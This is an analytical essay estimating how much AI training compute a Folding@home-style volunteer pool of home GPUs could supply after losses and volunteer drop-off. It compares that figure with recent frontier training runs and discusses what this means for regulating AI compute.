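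**Slow machines.** When participants combine their work in rounds, a slow computer either delays the others or misses the round. Covenant-72B's software used about 69% of the updates that participants submitted, although its cap on the number of updates may have excluded some good ones. The low estimate uses 70%, and the high estimate assumes better scheduling raises this to 95%.

**Checking.** Checking matters more in training than in protein simulation, because a faulty update can damage the model that everybody shares, while a faulty simulation spoils only one result. The estimates assume that 50% or 95% of the computing is left after checking, close to SETI@home's shares before and after it stopped repeating every calculation. Repetition is harder to use in training because tiny rounding differences between GPUs grow, so two correct results may not match. Covenant-72B's software instead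 tested updates on small samples of data, which needs much less computing but may miss subtle sabotage.

GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from their own memory, even in the best data centers, so they run below their theoretical maximum speed. Epoch AI assumes that training at a frontier data center achieves 30% of that maximum. The estimates for home GPUs use figures of 20% and 40%.

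| After applying | Low: share kept | Low: FLOP left | High: share kept | High: FLOP left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (280,000 current cards, 100 days) | – | 9.7 × 10^25 | – | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| Memory | 50% | 4.8 × 10^25 | 100% | 9.7 × 10^25 |
| Upload speed | 45% | 2.2 × 10^25 | 95% | 9.2 × 10^25 |
| Offline hours | 40% | 8.7 × 10^24 | 65% | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Slow machines | 70% | 6.1 × 10^24 | 95% | 5.7 × 10^25 |
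| Checking | 50% | 3.0 × 10^24 | 95% | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Hardware use | 20% | 6.1 × 10^23 | 40% | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The pool would keep between 0.6% and 22% of its theoretical capacity. Neither extreme is likely, because each requires all six factors to be at the same end of their ranges.

Some of these losses could easily overlap. Covenant-72B's 69% already excludes updates that failed its tests, so the checking factor covers only the computing used to repeat work. The hardware-use factor covers only the time when a card is on and has something to compute.

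Folding@home's 1.672 teraFLOPS per GPU raises a similar problem, because it may already allow for imperfect use of the hardware. It is only a third of what a good graphics card from 2014 could reach. The table below therefore makes no further deduction for imperfect use where it relies on Folding@home's speeds. Its figures after losses also exclude CPUs, which are too slow to contribute much to training.

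| Pool, over 100 days | FLOP before losses | FLOP after losses |
|---|---|---|
| Folding@home's 2020 peak | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Folding@home in October 2025 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^22 |
| The same 6,500 or so GPUs in October 2025, at 40 teraFLOPS each | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 |
| 280,000 current cards | 9.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^23 to 2.2 × 10^25 |

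### Why the same FLOP would teach a model less

Training with infrequent exchanges also makes each operation less useful, because the participants' copies of the model diverge when each participant trains alone for hundreds of steps. In experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data center to produce an equally good model, and a run with 280,000 would need more than 11 times as much.

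Splitting the model across cards would reduce this penalty, because each group of cards holding one complete copy counts as a single participant. Epoch AI uses the rule that the right amount of training compute grows with the square of a model's size. If we scale up from INTELLECT-1, which took 6 × 10^22 FLOP to train, the high estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP suits a model with about 190 billion parameters. One copy would need about 3 terabytes of memory, or about 250 home cards. With 65% of the pool online, there would be about 700 groups of that size. The low estimate suits a model with about 32 billion parameters and gives about 1,750 smaller groups.

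By the same extrapolation, these runs would need about four times as much compute as equivalent runs in a data center. The pool's 6 × 10^23 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would then achieve only as much as about 1.5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a data center. The extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, and the high estimate also requires home computers to share a model about 25 times as large as the one Pluralis's volunteers trained.

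### A surge instead of a constant peak

Folding@home's volunteers began leaving almost immediately, so 100 days at peak participation is unrealistic. A more realistic scenario is that the pool grows steadily for two weeks, then shrinks at the same rate as Folding@home's weekly user count, which fell by 44% in nine weeks and then halved every nine months.

The two weeks of growth equal 7 days at the full peak, the next nine weeks about 48, and the last 23 days about 12. The total is 67 days at the full peak instead of 100, which reduces the range for 280,000 current cards to between 4 × 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

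A year-long run would lose a larger share, since the same curve gives about 168 peak-days, less than half of what a constant peak would supply. If the organizers needed nine weeks after the peak to get their software working, the following 100 days would supply only about 49 peak-days. Folding@home already had working software in 2020 and still could not give its new volunteers enough work.

The curve tracks the number of users, but computing power may fall more slowly if the owners of the fastest machines stay longest. Rosetta@home's estimated computing power, however, halved about every 11 weeks between April and September 2020, as fast as Folding@home lost users early on.

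### Compared with recent models

In December 2026, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) disclosed how much compute Anthropic uses for training. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage.

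The statement does not cover every model. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir_Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more.

| Training run | FLOP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10^22 | Epoch AI |
| Covenant-72B | About 4.8 × 10^23 | Calculated from its parameters and training text |
| 280,000 current cards, 100-day surge | 4 × 10^23 to 1.4 × 10^25 | Conversion above |
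| GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus | Around 2 × 10^25 | Epoch AI |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Kaplan |

At best, a repeat of the 2020 surge with current cards would supply nearly as much compute as it took to train leading models from 2023 and 2024. At worst, it would match the compute used for Covenant-72B, which a few dozen participants trained on data-center GPUs. The 6,500 or so GPUs that Folding@home had in October 2025 could probably train a model the size of INTELLECT-1 if they were all current cards.

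Supplying 10^26 FLOP in a 100-day surge would take about 1.9 million current cards (about 1% of the world's capable GPUs) under the high assumptions, and 68 million (about 40%) under the low ones. Folding@home's 2020 peak drew 0.11–0.16%.

Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data center can train at 3 × 10^20 FLOP per second after allowing for imperfect hardware use. At that rate, it would take between 23 minutes and 13 hours to do the work of the whole 100-day surge.

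### How analysts use the Folding@home precedent

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses Folding@home as one of three guides to how large decentralized training could become. It multiplies the project's peak of 2.43 exaFLOPS by 100 days to get about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and notes that this is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4.

The 2.43 exaFLOPS is the website's x86-equivalent figure with the 50-day count. Using native units and the three-day count gives 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI also doesn't deduct the losses that training would involve, but it assumes 2020 hardware. The high estimate for current cards is 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so these differences roughly cancel in the most favorable case. A pool of that size could therefore supply Epoch AI's figure today, but only if nearly everything goes well and nobody leaves.

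The other two guides are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, the data-center GPUs that trained INTELLECT-1, and thinks a significant fraction may sit idle for long periods. It values the Bitcoin network's equipment at about $30 billion, which is roughly enough money to build a site that could train a model using 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. The lower number evidently comes from Folding@home, and using the native three-day figure would reduce it to about sevenfold. The upper number depends on Bitcoin, whose miners earn money, so it is weak evidence about volunteers. Epoch AI expects the technical problems to be solvable but is less confident that such networks can gather enough computers.

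Companies that build these networks are more willing to rely on the precedent. Gensyn's *GPT@home* opens with Folding@home's 2.4 exaFLOPS from 2 million devices and argues that the future of training is decentralized. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* acknowledges that internet connections are 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center, but argues that no fundamental technical obstacle prevents volunteers from training AI. Both companies would benefit if investors and volunteers accepted these claims.

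Others doubt that the comparison holds at all. In the forum thread *how feasible costly would it be to train a very large ai*, someone suggested that a network like Folding@home might train large neural networks. Their friend was "highly skeptical" that single GPUs in separate homes could do so, because of communication delays. Volunteers have since trained Pluralis's 7.5-billion-parameter model together, but this doesn't show that hundreds of thousands of them could train one.

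The precedent also matters for regulation because governments can monitor a few huge data centers much more easily than computers in people's homes. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind the frontier. backslashN worries that Anthropic's low figure makes such proposals harder to enforce, since less unmonitored hardware would be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir_Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

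### A large hidden supply or a ceiling?

One reason to think there is a large hidden supply is that so few people took part. On a typical day at Folding@home's peak, more than 99.8% of the world's capable GPUs were not working for it, and many of their owners had probably never heard of it. The project also had more volunteers than work, so its three-day count missed people whose computers were waiting for work. But even the website's 50-day list implies only about 650,000 GPUs in April 2020, and counting all of them would a little more than double the estimates.

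Improving technology strengthens the case. Current graphics cards are many times faster than the ones Folding@home assumed, and Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms, which let developers train more capable models with the same compute. Data centers benefit from both, so volunteers wouldn't necessarily get closer to the frontier, but they could still train more capable models than before, which is what matters to someone worried about models reaching a fixed level of danger.

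Reinforcement learning may suit volunteers better than initial training, because participants can work independently to generate a model's attempts at problems. In INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that trained the model, so about 80% of the work needed little communication. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model a great deal. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical results from initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

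Memory is still a problem for home computers, because a machine needs access to the whole model to generate attempts. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Even at 4 bits each, they would fill a 16-gigabyte graphics card, leaving no room for the calculations.

The argument for a ceiling on participation is that Folding@home had nearly every advantage in 2020 but reached only about 280,000 GPUs, some of them in data centers, and then lost most of its users. An AI project would have trouble finding a cause as popular as fighting a pandemic, and many people might object to the technology or suspect that a company would profit from their electricity.

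SETI@home drew a larger share of the world's PCs around 2000 than Folding@home did in 2020, without an emergency. A project that people badly wanted to succeed, and that had enough work for every computer, might draw a larger share than either. But it would need about seven times as many GPUs as Folding@home had at its peak to supply 10^26 FLOP in a 100-day surge, even on the most favorable assumptions about losses.

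Payment could attract people who would never volunteer, as Bitcoin did. But paying to use home cards is a poor deal for a company that wants to train a model. An H100 does roughly five or six times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as an RTX 5060, and it doesn't depend on a home internet connection. The 280,000 current cards have the same theoretical speed as about 11,000 H100s, while Epoch AI puts Anthropic's New Carlisle site alone at the equivalent of 300,000. Volunteers' computing is attractive mainly because it is free, so the 2020 peak is a better guide than the size of the Bitcoin network to what an AI project could gather.
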